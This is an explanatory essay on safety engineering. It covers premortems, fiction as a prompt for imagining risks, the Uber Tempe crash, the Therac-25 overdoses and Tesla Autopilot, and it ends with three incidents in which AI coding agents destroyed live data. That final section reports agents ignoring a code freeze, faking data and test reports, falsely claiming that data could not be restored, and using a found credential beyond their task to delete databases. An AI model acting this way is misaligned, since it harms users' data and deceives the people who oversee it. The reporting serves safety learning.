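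The best evidence that premortems find real risks comes from a 2016 study by Gallop and colleagues, which Collins describes. They gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse. Some teams had learned to brainstorm and others to run a premortem, and each had 45 minutes. Senior faculty members scored the results without knowing which technique a team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding rare, severe risks that planners had missed in the historical case behind the exercise. But the study had only about twenty teams, and no team had to carry out its plan.

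There is less evidence about what happens after a premortem. Army cadets committed fewer fouls in field exercises when they planned with a premortem than when they used a standard military review, and the planning took no longer. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and strongly endorsed the technique. However, that evidence comes from an organisation that had already adopted the method.

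*Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) reports a less encouraging result. Ten teams, with 68 people in total, held premortems early in a year-long project. On average they listed 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. One common reason was that the game was too complex, yet few teams scaled their plans back. Adding a remedy to a plan is probably easier than giving up a feature, even when the feature is using up the time for testing.

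The timing of the premortem also matters. The Alliance for Decision Education warns that a team facing a deadline tends to avoid hard truths in favour of speed. Participants in a session held the week before release will know that it is too late for most remedies.

Teams must also decide whether to keep a record. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have run premortems in government, held them privately with a trusted group and wrote nothing down. They feared leaks and worried that some participants would use the exercise to weaken or delay a plan. Collins recommends documenting every risk. For a system that can injure people, a written list is much better, because it shows later whether the team had failed to examine a harm or had accepted the risk of it. It also makes the team more accountable, which gives a nervous company a reason not to hold the meeting.

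### Three stories as prompts

People who have worked on a product for a year may struggle to imagine it hurting anyone. A well-known story can help them imagine it if they turn the story into a question about their own product.

In the film *M3GAN* (2022), Gemma, a roboticist at a toy company, takes in her orphaned eight-year-old niece, Cady, while developing a robot companion for children. According to the studio's synopsis, Gemma is under "intense pressure at work" when she pairs the prototype with Cady. She tells it to protect Cady emotionally and physically, which the entertainment site Inverse calls ill-advised. The instruction doesn't limit how the robot may do this, and it starts killing whatever it considers a threat. In the plot summary in Fugitives' *‘M3GAN’ Ending, Explained*, the board approves the launch after a successful demonstration, and Gemma later realises that she never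 activated the parental controls.

The obvious missing safeguard is parental controls, but the timing is more instructive. Gemma eventually decides to delay the launch, according to the scene list in Kinolab's *M3GAN (2022)*. The delay can't protect Cady, who already lives with the prototype, and every death in the film happens before the toy goes on sale. Parental controls might not have been enough anyway, because the robot switches itself back on after Gemma powers it off. A team could ask which of its planned protections are missing from the version somebody is already using.

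In *RoboCop* (1987), Dick Jones, an executive at Omni Consumer Products, demonstrates an armed police robot, ED-209, to his colleagues. Another executive, Kinney, points a pistol at the robot as instructed. He then drops it, but ED-209 fails to recognise this and shoots him dead. The demonstration had no independent way to stop the robot, and wouldn't have needed one if the guns had been unloaded. Later in the film, ED-209 tumbles down a staircase, a weakness that one trial in an ordinary building would have exposed. A real team can ask what its own system would do if it missed the signal that the danger was over, and who would be standing in front of it during the test.

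The best of the three prompts comes from Michael Crichton's novel *Jurassic Park* (1990), and it involves no violence. A computer counts the park's cloned dinosaurs. The staff enter the number they expect, and the computer stops counting when it reaches that number, so it can reveal a missing animal but never an extra one. Nobody worries about extra animals because the park has created only females. When a sceptical visitor has the staff search for a higher number, the count goes up, because the dinosaurs have been breeding.

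The park needed a count with no upper limit. Real designs can have the same blind spot. Boeing's abandoned MCAS indicator could not have shown a false activation. A test that checks whether an AI agent changed the three files it was asked to change will also miss a change to a fourth. A team could ask whether its monitoring can show a result that everyone thinks is impossible.

### Where the stories mislead

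The doll in M3GAN becomes self-aware and jealous, which is more dramatic than a software fault. A team that takes the plot too literally will look for signs of malice in its product and may overlook ordinary faults. Complaints about a real talking doll, My Friend Cayla, sold from 2014 to 2017, concerned recordings of children and the risk of hacking, and Germany banned it as a surveillance device. ED-209's killing of Kinney in RoboCop is closer to what most accident reports describe, because it results from a failure of perception.

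Stories also tend to have a villain. In *Jurassic Park*, a programmer named Dennis Nedry shuts down the park's security to steal dinosaur embryos. Readers remember him, but the animals were breeding and some had left the island before he touched anything. Dismissing him would not have changed the counting program. Epstein's killer-robot story avoids this problem because two companies share the blame.

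Mistaking a vivid story for a likely one is a subtler error. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, calls it generalising from fictional evidence. He first used the phrase in a 2003 talk, according to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* (Nesov, Ravid and steven0461). In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) argues that writers choose events because they are entertaining. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who doubts that anyone has seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct without warning. Such a film would be dull, however probable the event. An author must also choose one version of events, and can't give the hero a sword with 30 per cent probability and a crowbar with 20 per cent. Each added detail makes the exact sequence less likely, even though it makes the story more convincing.

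Yudkowsky's main point is that people who begin with a film skip the work of finding the right scenario to examine. He measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds in favour of a claim. If a scenario as specific as the plot of *The Matrix* starts at odds of one to 2<sup>100</sup>, 98 bits bring the odds to one to four, enough for it to deserve serious attention. Ten more bits raise them to 256 to one. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to find the scenario rather than to confirm it. He says few viewers believe the film, but they treat it as an illustrative historical case, and it crowds out scenarios they might have thought of themselves.

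In *Fictional evidence vs fictional insight*, Wei Dai (2010) replies that fiction can give insight even if it can't provide much evidence. People overlook possibilities that deserve some probability, and a story can supply one. An ideal reasoner would have no use for such insight, having already considered every possibility. One reader objected that people should get these ideas by asking directly what could happen, not what would make a good plot. That is a fair ideal, and hazard analysis attempts it. But *Jurassic Park* can quickly give someone the idea of a capped count, which is useful even though the story is invented.

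Yudkowsky's objection also applies to the premortem, which is a short piece of fiction that the team writes about its own product. Bettin and colleagues point out that the leader declares the failure certain so that nobody wastes time arguing about how likely it is. The resulting list therefore doesn't show how likely each failure is, and ten people may write down the same one only because they have seen the same film. A drop in the team's confidence doesn't show that the plan is bad either, since people explain an outcome more readily once they take it as given. The same habit contributes to hindsight bias after real accidents.

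The team has to estimate likelihood from something else, such as test results or records of past failures. *RiskLens* (2026) describes an earlier tool, Farsight, that finds incident reports resembling the AI application a developer is building. *RiskLens* itself examines how a product's technical, operational and user-facing attributes can help rank past incidents by relevance. A real incident is a better prompt than a film because it has happened at least once. But reporters also prefer vivid events, so a collection of incidents is still a poor guide to how often each kind occurs.

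Many items on a premortem list don't need a probability. Asking the park's computer to look for one more dinosaur takes a few seconds, and a team should just run a check that quick. Estimates matter for items that take a lot of time or money, such as adding a second sensor or postponing a launch, because somebody will want to know how much the delay would reduce the risk.

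## Removing or replacing a safeguard

Estimating how much a safeguard reduces a risk is easiest when the safeguard already exists, because someone can count what it catches. Uber's self-driving division had a safeguard on its test cars, and Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) had several on the radiotherapy machine that preceded its Therac-25. Both companies gave these up for reasons their engineers found sensible and expected software or a person to do the same job, but neither seems to have first counted what the safeguards caught.

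At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the fullest account. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own driving software, eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. An Uber employee, the vehicle operator, sat at the wheel with orders to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The software had been driving for 19 minutes. The road was dry and had street lighting, but there was no crosswalk where Herzberg was crossing.

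### The last six seconds

Uber's software classified each detected object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It then used the usual goal of that class and the object's earlier positions, its tracking history, to predict where the object would go. The usual goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was to continue along the lane. Whenever the class changed, the software dropped the history and treated the object as new. An object classified as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still.

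| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | What the car did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way | Drove on at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | Drove on |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | Drove on |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Drove on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and other | Standing still or along the next lane | Drove on |
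| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | Drove on |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Drove on |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognised an emergency and held back its brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | The operator turned the wheel |

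Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time. Her earlier positions would have shown this, but the software kept discarding them. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because it gave pedestrians the goal of crossing a road only near a crosswalk. It could still have used her speed to predict a crossing path if it had kept her in the pedestrian class for long enough.

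Uber knew that people cross roads in the middle of a block, but its software had no way to account for this. The company's training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they met them routinely. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed, and added mid-block crossing to the goals a pedestrian could have. In Uber's own simulation, a version from September 2018 classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the impact, started braking more than four seconds before it, and avoided her. Uber's engineers knew the details of this crash when they made the changes, so the result is weak evidence of how the new version would handle a different pedestrian.

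### Why the car held back its brakes

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then withheld braking for one second or until the operator took over. During this delay it checked the hazard and looked for another path, without alerting the operator. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision afterwards, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

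Uber's reason was that the software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and a car that stops suddenly for no reason can cause a crash. The company had some grounds for worry. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of those followed sudden braking.

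The recorded speeds allow a rough check on the effect of these design choices. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was doing 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Stopping from speed *v* within distance *d* takes a deceleration of *v*²/2*d*, here about 8.4 metres per second squared. The police measured the car's maximum braking on that road at about 9. The brakes were therefore just strong enough to stop the car in time, but brakes take a fraction of a second to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her at low speed.

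If Uber had removed only the one-second pause before braking, its limits would have made the braking build up so slowly that the car would still have hit the pedestrian at between 30 and 35 mph, instead of 39. Removing only the limits would have helped about as little, because the pause left just 0.2 seconds, in which even full braking would have cut the speed by about 4 mph. The car could have stopped, or nearly stopped, only if Uber had removed both. Uber later removed the pause, quadrupled the rate at which braking could build up, and let the car brake hard to soften a collision. It reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

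Press reports suggest that Uber also had a less technical motive. Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees in 2018 and read internal e-mails, reported that the division's managers feared the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, might shut it down. They planned to take him for a ride in about April and to hold a public demonstration at the end of the year. In November 2017 a member of the product team sent round a document that allowed one "bad experience" per ride in that demonstration. Two days later several engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. A few weeks later they restored some of the swerving, but not the hard braking.

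The engineers gave safety as the reason in their e-mail, writing that sudden manoeuvres were risky if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. Matousek and Bort, in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, also report that a wish to impress Khosrowshahi was part of the motive. The timing of two messages does not show whether the demonstration caused the crash. Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'* describes a staff meeting after the investigation appeared, at which Khosrowshahi used those words several times.

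Brad Templeton makes a fair point in Uber's defence in his 4brad post *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*. Early emergency braking systems could not tell a stopped car from a bridge, so a car that acted on every warning would have braked at each bridge. Leaving such a system off is different from disabling a safeguard that works. But Templeton finds it hard to see why the car did not at least alert the operator when it detected a probable obstacle. An alert would not have jolted a passenger or startled the driver behind.

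### Volvo's own emergency braking

Volvo built the XC90 with City Safety, a system that provides forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking and can detect pedestrians and cyclists. In Uber's test cars, City Safety worked whenever a person was driving but switched off automatically whenever Uber's unfinished software took control.

Uber and Volvo gave the same two reasons. Both systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misread the other's signals. And if both systems sent a braking command, the brake module had no way to prioritize one over the other.

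The NTSB accepted that these were real complications, but faulted Uber for switching off Volvo's system, City Safety, without replacing everything it did. City Safety would warn the driver and brake to soften a collision it could not prevent. Uber's software gave no warning until 0.2 seconds before the impact, and even when it braked, it did not use the brakes' full force. In some respects, it was worse at avoiding collisions than the system it replaced. Federal rules allowed the change because US safety standards did not require automatic emergency braking.

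Uber had solved both technical problems by the time it returned to public roads on 20 December 2018, nine months after the crash. It had moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's command should take priority. A team with a ride due in April would have struggled to spare nine months, but Uber could have driven more slowly in the meantime. At the software's braking limit, a car needs about 29 metres to stop from 45 mph, the top speed in Uber's Tempe tests, and about 9 metres from 25 mph.

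### How much the braking was worth

After the crash, Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done. Its engineers varied the pedestrian's walking speed and crossing angle in 20 ways that fitted the video. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the 20 variations, the car slowed enough for the pedestrian to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

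These figures allow a rough estimate of the safeguard's effect. A collision happens only if the software misjudges the pedestrian, the operator misses her and the emergency braking falls short. If the three failures are independent, their probabilities multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that the software misjudges one crossing pedestrian in 10,000 and the operator misses one in ten of those. Without emergency braking, that would mean one collision in 100,000 encounters. With City Safety on, only 3 in 20 of those collisions would still happen, or about one in 670,000 encounters. Switching it off therefore multiplies collisions by 20/3, or about 6.7. This factor doesn't depend on how often the software and the operator fail, as long as the braking fails independently of them.

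The 6.7 figure depends on favorable assumptions in the simulation. Volvo was testing its own product, and it assumed ideal sensors and pedestrians who walked in a straight line at a steady speed. Its pedestrian braking was meant for speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than that when the brakes would have come on. All 20 variations simulate the same pedestrian crossing, so they cannot show how the system would respond to a child running out from behind a van.

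The braking also helped in other tests, however. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, re-enacted the crash on a closed course with the same model of Volvo at the same speed and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety, found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment could avoid an adult crossing the road at speeds up to 37 mph. The true factor on a real street is probably below 6.7, but the braking would almost certainly have helped.

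Safeguards can also share a cause of failure, as when two angle sensors ice up together. The chance that both fail is the chance that one fails times the chance that the other fails given that the first has failed, which is often much higher than its usual chance of failing. Consider two devices that each fail once in 1,000 demands. If their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million demands. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as the loss of a shared power supply, they fail together about once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it can account for nearly all of the risk in a system with backups.

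A team cannot work out the value of a second operator just by multiplying the two operators' miss rates, because people can miss the same hazards and can also affect each other's attention. In an invented example, two operators in a car each miss 10% of hazards. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1%. On a dark road, though, a hazard that one person misses is hard for the other to see as well. If the second operator misses half of what the first misses, the pair misses 5%, so the second operator adds less protection than the 1% figure suggests. But a colleague in the next seat also makes it awkward to watch television. If an operator alone misses 30% of hazards, removing the colleague raises the misses from 5% to 30%.

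### The operator as the remaining safeguard

Uber's test cars originally carried two people. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, and the other sat beside them and noted anything unusual on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person at the wheel. A new tablet had made the notes quicker to enter, and Uber told investigators that using one person per car let it put more cars on the road.

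When Uber cut its backup drivers from two per car to one, a pair of drivers could log twice as many miles, according to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*. Templeton thinks this makes sense only for a company in an extreme hurry. Safety drivers are easy to hire, and most teams run short of test cars first, so cutting to one driver speeds up testing only for the few weeks it takes to recruit more. Some employees raised safety concerns about the change, according to New York Times reporting cited in Morris's *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (2018). Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that operations manager Robbie Miller asked for the second person back days before the fatal crash.

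The order of the two changes made things worse. In November 2017, only weeks after Uber had removed the second operator, the engineers sent the e-mail that left emergency braking to the remaining one. Anyone judging either change alone could have pointed to the other safeguard as the backup.

The operator in the Tempe crash had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Her phone streamed a television show throughout her last trip, and she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put it. On the first lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road where the car hit Herzberg about 23 minutes later. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. An attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to start responding, and the NTSB concluded that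 this would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of attention in people who watch a machine that is usually right. She broke a clear rule against phones, but Uber caught 18 operators breaking that rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber had a camera pointing at every operator, but by its own account it checked the video infrequently and usually only after somebody had reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at this operator's video before the crash. Finding so many violations with so little checking suggests that the job itself was wearing down people's attention.

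Complacency also makes operators worse at catching failures as the software improves. The NTSB cites research in which people were poorer at detecting failures in systems that seldom failed. Suppose a car needs its operator to intervene once every 1,000 miles, and the operator misses one intervention in 20. That gives one collision every 20,000 miles. If engineers improve the software so that it needs intervention only once every 10,000 miles, but the operator, after weeks in which nothing happens, now misses half of the interventions, there is still one collision every 20,000 miles.

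The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses how automating an industrial process can increase the problems with its human operators instead of removing them. In a passage quoted in Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020), she explains that automation takes away the easy parts of a job and can make the difficult parts harder. Ordinary drivers constantly practise braking and steering, but Uber's operator had to perform a difficult manoeuvre with a couple of seconds' notice after 19 minutes of doing neither.

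*The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends the idea to the usual remedies for human error, including training and procedures, which can also add to the problem they are supposed to solve. Uber gave its operators at least three weeks of training, and a procedure told them to hover with their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake. Holding that position is tiring during a shift in which almost nothing happens, and Uber seldom checked whether operators were doing it. When testing resumed, Uber went back to two people in each car and added a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.

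### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot leaves the same supervising job to ordinary drivers, who have no training course and no supervisor. It steers and keeps its distance from the car in front, but the driver must watch the road constantly. The NTSB found inattention and overreliance on the automation among the causes of two crashes, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and in Culver City, California, in 2018. After the Williston crash, the agency asked six carmakers to develop better ways of sensing whether a driver was engaged. Tesla relied mainly on detecting the slight turning force of a hand on the steering wheel, which doesn't show whether the driver is watching the road.

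In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, concluded that Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. Tesla did not accept the regulator's analysis but issued a software update that added more alerts. In April 2024 the regulator began investigating whether the update was adequate, because cars that had received it were still crashing.

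In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, that killed Naibel Benavides Leon, and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The driver was reaching for a dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. Tesla argued that this made him solely to blame. In January 2026 the company stopped supplying Autopilot with new cars in the United States and Canada. It still sells a more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which also depends on an attentive driver.

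### The Therac-25's missing interlocks

Radiotherapy machines provide clear evidence of the value of an independent safeguard, because the same software error existed on one machine with such a safeguard and one without. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the case from lawsuits and regulators' files.

The Therac-25 treats tumours with either an electron beam or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fires a much stronger electron beam, with about 100 times the current, at a metal target, and a filter then spreads and weakens the X-rays. A turntable moves the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. If the strong beam comes on without the target and filter in place, the patient receives a massive overdose.

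Manufacturers traditionally guarded against this with interlocks, electrical or mechanical devices that prevent the beam from starting unless everything is in position. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that worked independently of its computer. On the Therac-25, AECL used software for most of these safety functions and left out some of the hardware safeguards. Eleven machines went into use, and between June 1985 and January 1987 six patients received massive overdoses.

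The best-understood accidents happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. On 21 March 1986 an operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and part of it could miss a correction made during that time. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed an underdose. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as she usually did. Later simulations suggest that the patient received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose of 180. He died five months later. Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within a month.

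The Therac-20 had the same error. At a radiotherapy school in Chicago, the machine's fuses blew and breakers tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class of students started, then stopped for months. After hearing about Tyler, the physicist Frank Borger worked out that the students were triggering the bug by editing the data in unusual ways. Each time, the Therac-20's protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on, and nobody was hurt. The blown fuses had been evidence of the bug since the day the centre acquired the machine, but nobody before Borger had traced them to the software.

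AECL's safety analysis could not have shown what the company was giving up. The fault tree it drew up in March 1983 assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and left out any that remained. AECL gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in 100 billion, without justification. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company blamed a faulty switch, improved the way the machine sensed the turntable's position and told hospitals the new design was at least five orders of magnitude safer. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, later developed burns, staff ruled out an overdose partly because of that claim.

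Three parties asked AECL for an independent check on the turntable: a consultant in September 1985, the Canadian radiation regulator in November and the Hamilton clinic's lawyer in January 1986. AECL did not fit one at the time. The device might not have prevented the Tyler overdoses, which also involved the beam settings, but interlocks like the Therac-20's would have.

AECL had also weakened the operators' role as a safeguard. It originally made them type the treatment data a second time at the console to check what they had set by hand in the treatment room. When they complained that this took too long, AECL let them copy the values by pressing the return key. One therapist reported an average of 40 machine faults on some days, and operators usually responded by pressing the key to proceed. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that her instructors had told her of so many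 safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. On the day of the first Tyler accident, the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

All of this can be explained without a deadline. Leveson and Turner describe a wider trend in which companies either found hardware backups too expensive or trusted software more. After AECL recalled the Therac-25 in 1987, its redesign included hardware safeguards against software errors. The trend continued, however, and three decades later Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that engineers still use. Such a backup may look independent on a diagram even though it depends on software.

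### Before taking a safeguard out

Before removing a safeguard, a team should write down what the safeguard caught, what will replace it, whether the replacement is independent, and who approves the change. The table gives these answers for three of the removals.

| | Volvo's emergency braking | Uber's second operator | The Therac-20's interlocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What did it catch? | 17 of 20 simulated collisions, but Volvo ran the simulation after the crash | No count on record | The software error behind the Tyler overdoses, as blown fuses |
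| What replaced it? | Weaker braking and the operator | A tablet and the remaining operator | Checks in the software |
| Was the replacement independent? | No, Uber's braking depended on the software that had misjudged the pedestrian | No, the same person now did both jobs | No, the software that set up the beam also checked it |
| Who examined the risk? | Uber had no manager whose only job was safety | The same | AECL, with an analysis that left out programming errors |

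Engineers can find out what a safeguard catches by leaving it running and recording every time it acts. If it interferes with the new system, they can often disconnect its output and log what it would have done. Some safeguards exist for events so rare that the log will be empty for months, which doesn't prove that the safeguard is useless. The team then has to stage the event, as Thatcham Research did with a dummy and a bicycle. Uber could have commissioned the same test before its cars drove on Mill Avenue.

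The replacement then needs to pass the same cases with the old safeguard switched off. It helps to compare the two function by function. Uber's software could brake, so it would have matched Volvo's on a short checklist. A longer one would have exposed gaps in warning the driver, braking at full force and softening an unavoidable collision.

To check that a replacement is independent, the team can ask which single fault would both disable it and cause the failure it guards against, considering people as well as equipment. If the replacement relies on an attentive operator, the team should look for other changes that make the operator's job harder or duller. It should therefore keep one list of all removals, including those that other departments made. One engineer told Business Insider that teams in Uber's division did not always know when another team had disabled a feature.

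Whoever approves removing a safeguard should be able to refuse and should gain nothing from the time saved. At Uber, the head of operations also did the safety manager's job, despite having no background in safety management. After the crash, the company set up a safety department separate from development and testing, and let any employee request a halt to tests. As an outside check, the NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to submit a plan for handling crash risk and inattentive operators, and have experts review it before issuing a permit.

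The approval should state the reason for the change and the condition that would reverse it. Leveson and Turner advise engineers to record why they made each design decision, so that nobody undoes it by accident. The reason may also stop applying. Uber switched off Volvo's braking because of a clash of radar frequencies, and with a note of that reason, the next engineer would have known to switch the braking back on after changing the frequency.

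A team with a fixed deadline may not have time to get a replacement safeguard ready. It can then keep the old safeguard or limit what the system does until the replacement is ready. Uber already kept its Tempe tests off highways and out of heavy rain and snow, but it did not restrict driving at night.

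## Limiting what an AI agent can do on live systems

An AI agent combines a language model with a program that carries out what the model writes. The program gives the model a task, runs the command the model writes in response, and returns the result so the model can write the next command, until the task is done. A wrong command from an agent takes effect within seconds, while one from a chatbot does nothing until a person copies it, and that person may notice the mistake.

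An agent's commands run with the permissions of whoever started it. If a developer can delete the company's customer database from a laptop, an agent on that laptop can usually do so too. Companies therefore try to keep agents away from the live system, the one their customers use, and let them work on a test copy. In three accidents in 2025 and 2026, the agent reached live data anyway.

### Replit, July 2025

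Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. In July 2025 he was building an app on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs from plain-language requests. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates his first serious complaint to 17 July, when he posted that the agent kept covering up bugs with fake data and false test reports. The next day he posted that it had deleted his database.

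Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program. The freeze existed only as text, in messages to the agent, eleven of them in capitals by SaaStr's count, and in a rule in the project's instruction file. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the rule forbade changes without explicit permission and required the agent to show every proposed change first. After a query returned no data, the agent ran a command that alters the database's tables, and the live records of about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies disappeared.

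The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a statement instead of relying on it.

Replit used one database for development, preview and the live app, which SaaStr had not realised. Another customer found this out when a test sign-up appeared among the live records, as described in the Replit forum thread *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?* With separate test and live databases, the agent's command would have damaged only test data, whatever instructions it had ignored.

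Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. According to NDTV, he promised a refund and a post-mortem. Replit began giving every app two databases, improved its restore function and announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent without changing anything. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and sees only a read-only copy. However, publishing an app still applies the agent's structural changes in the test database, including deleted tables, to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

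### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. He hosted its course platform on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and managed it with Terraform, a tool that builds servers and databases from a written description. Terraform lists the real resources it manages in a state file, and its "destroy" command deletes everything on that list.

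Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, published in March, describes the night of 26 February 2026, when he was adding a second website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent recommended a separate Terraform project, but he used the existing one to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also just changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the whole platform as missing and planned to create it again.

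In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says the plan had about a hundred resources, when he had expected five or six. He was running the agent in a mode that skips permission requests, so it started creating them while he was still thinking about the number. He stopped it and told it to delete only the duplicates.

Meanwhile Grigorev copied over an archive containing the old state file and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, which replaced the new state file with the one describing the live platform. It then proposed running "destroy" because this would be simpler than deleting the duplicates individually. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let the agent run it. The command deleted the database, the network and the servers, along with two and a half years of students' homework and projects.

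He expected to restore the previous night's backup, but AWS had deleted the automatic backups along with the database. He bought a higher level of support, which added about 10 per cent to his bill. AWS found a copy that customers cannot see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

Fortune (2026) names a small setup mistake on a new laptop as the root cause. That mistake started the sequence, but it would have been harmless if Grigorev had used the separate project the agent recommended. That project would have had no old state file to lose, so he would have had no duplicates to clean up and no archive to copy. He blames himself, and says he relied too much on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested.

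### PocketOS, April 2026

An AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car-rental companies. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026, and *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, covers the first 30 hours. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model, was doing a routine task on the company's test system when it hit a credential mismatch. It searched for another credential and found a token, a string that works as a password for programs, in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, that held both the live database and its backups. The request took nine seconds.

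Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no records of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's side. A volume deleted through the company's website stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but a request sent directly by a program deleted it immediately. Railway also kept its own copies at another site and later used them to recover all of PocketOS's data. PocketOS had an independent backup the whole time but could not see or restore it.

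Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, though he concedes that Railway's process made it hard to know which to choose. The narrower tokens he describes partly support Crane's account, because they are limited to a workspace, a project or an environment such as the test system. Adding an address to a live service needs access to the live environment, so even a carefully chosen token might have been able to delete the volume.

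A 48-hour period for undoing the deletion would have been enough, since Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Railway knew that programs' deletions had no such period. In *Postgres volume lost* (2026), a thread on its support forum, an employee told a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April that the 48 hours applied only to deletions made on the website. A week after the PocketOS accident, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that the same 48 hours would apply to deletions requested by programs. It also began delaying the deletion of backups and said it would make clearer what each token gives access to.

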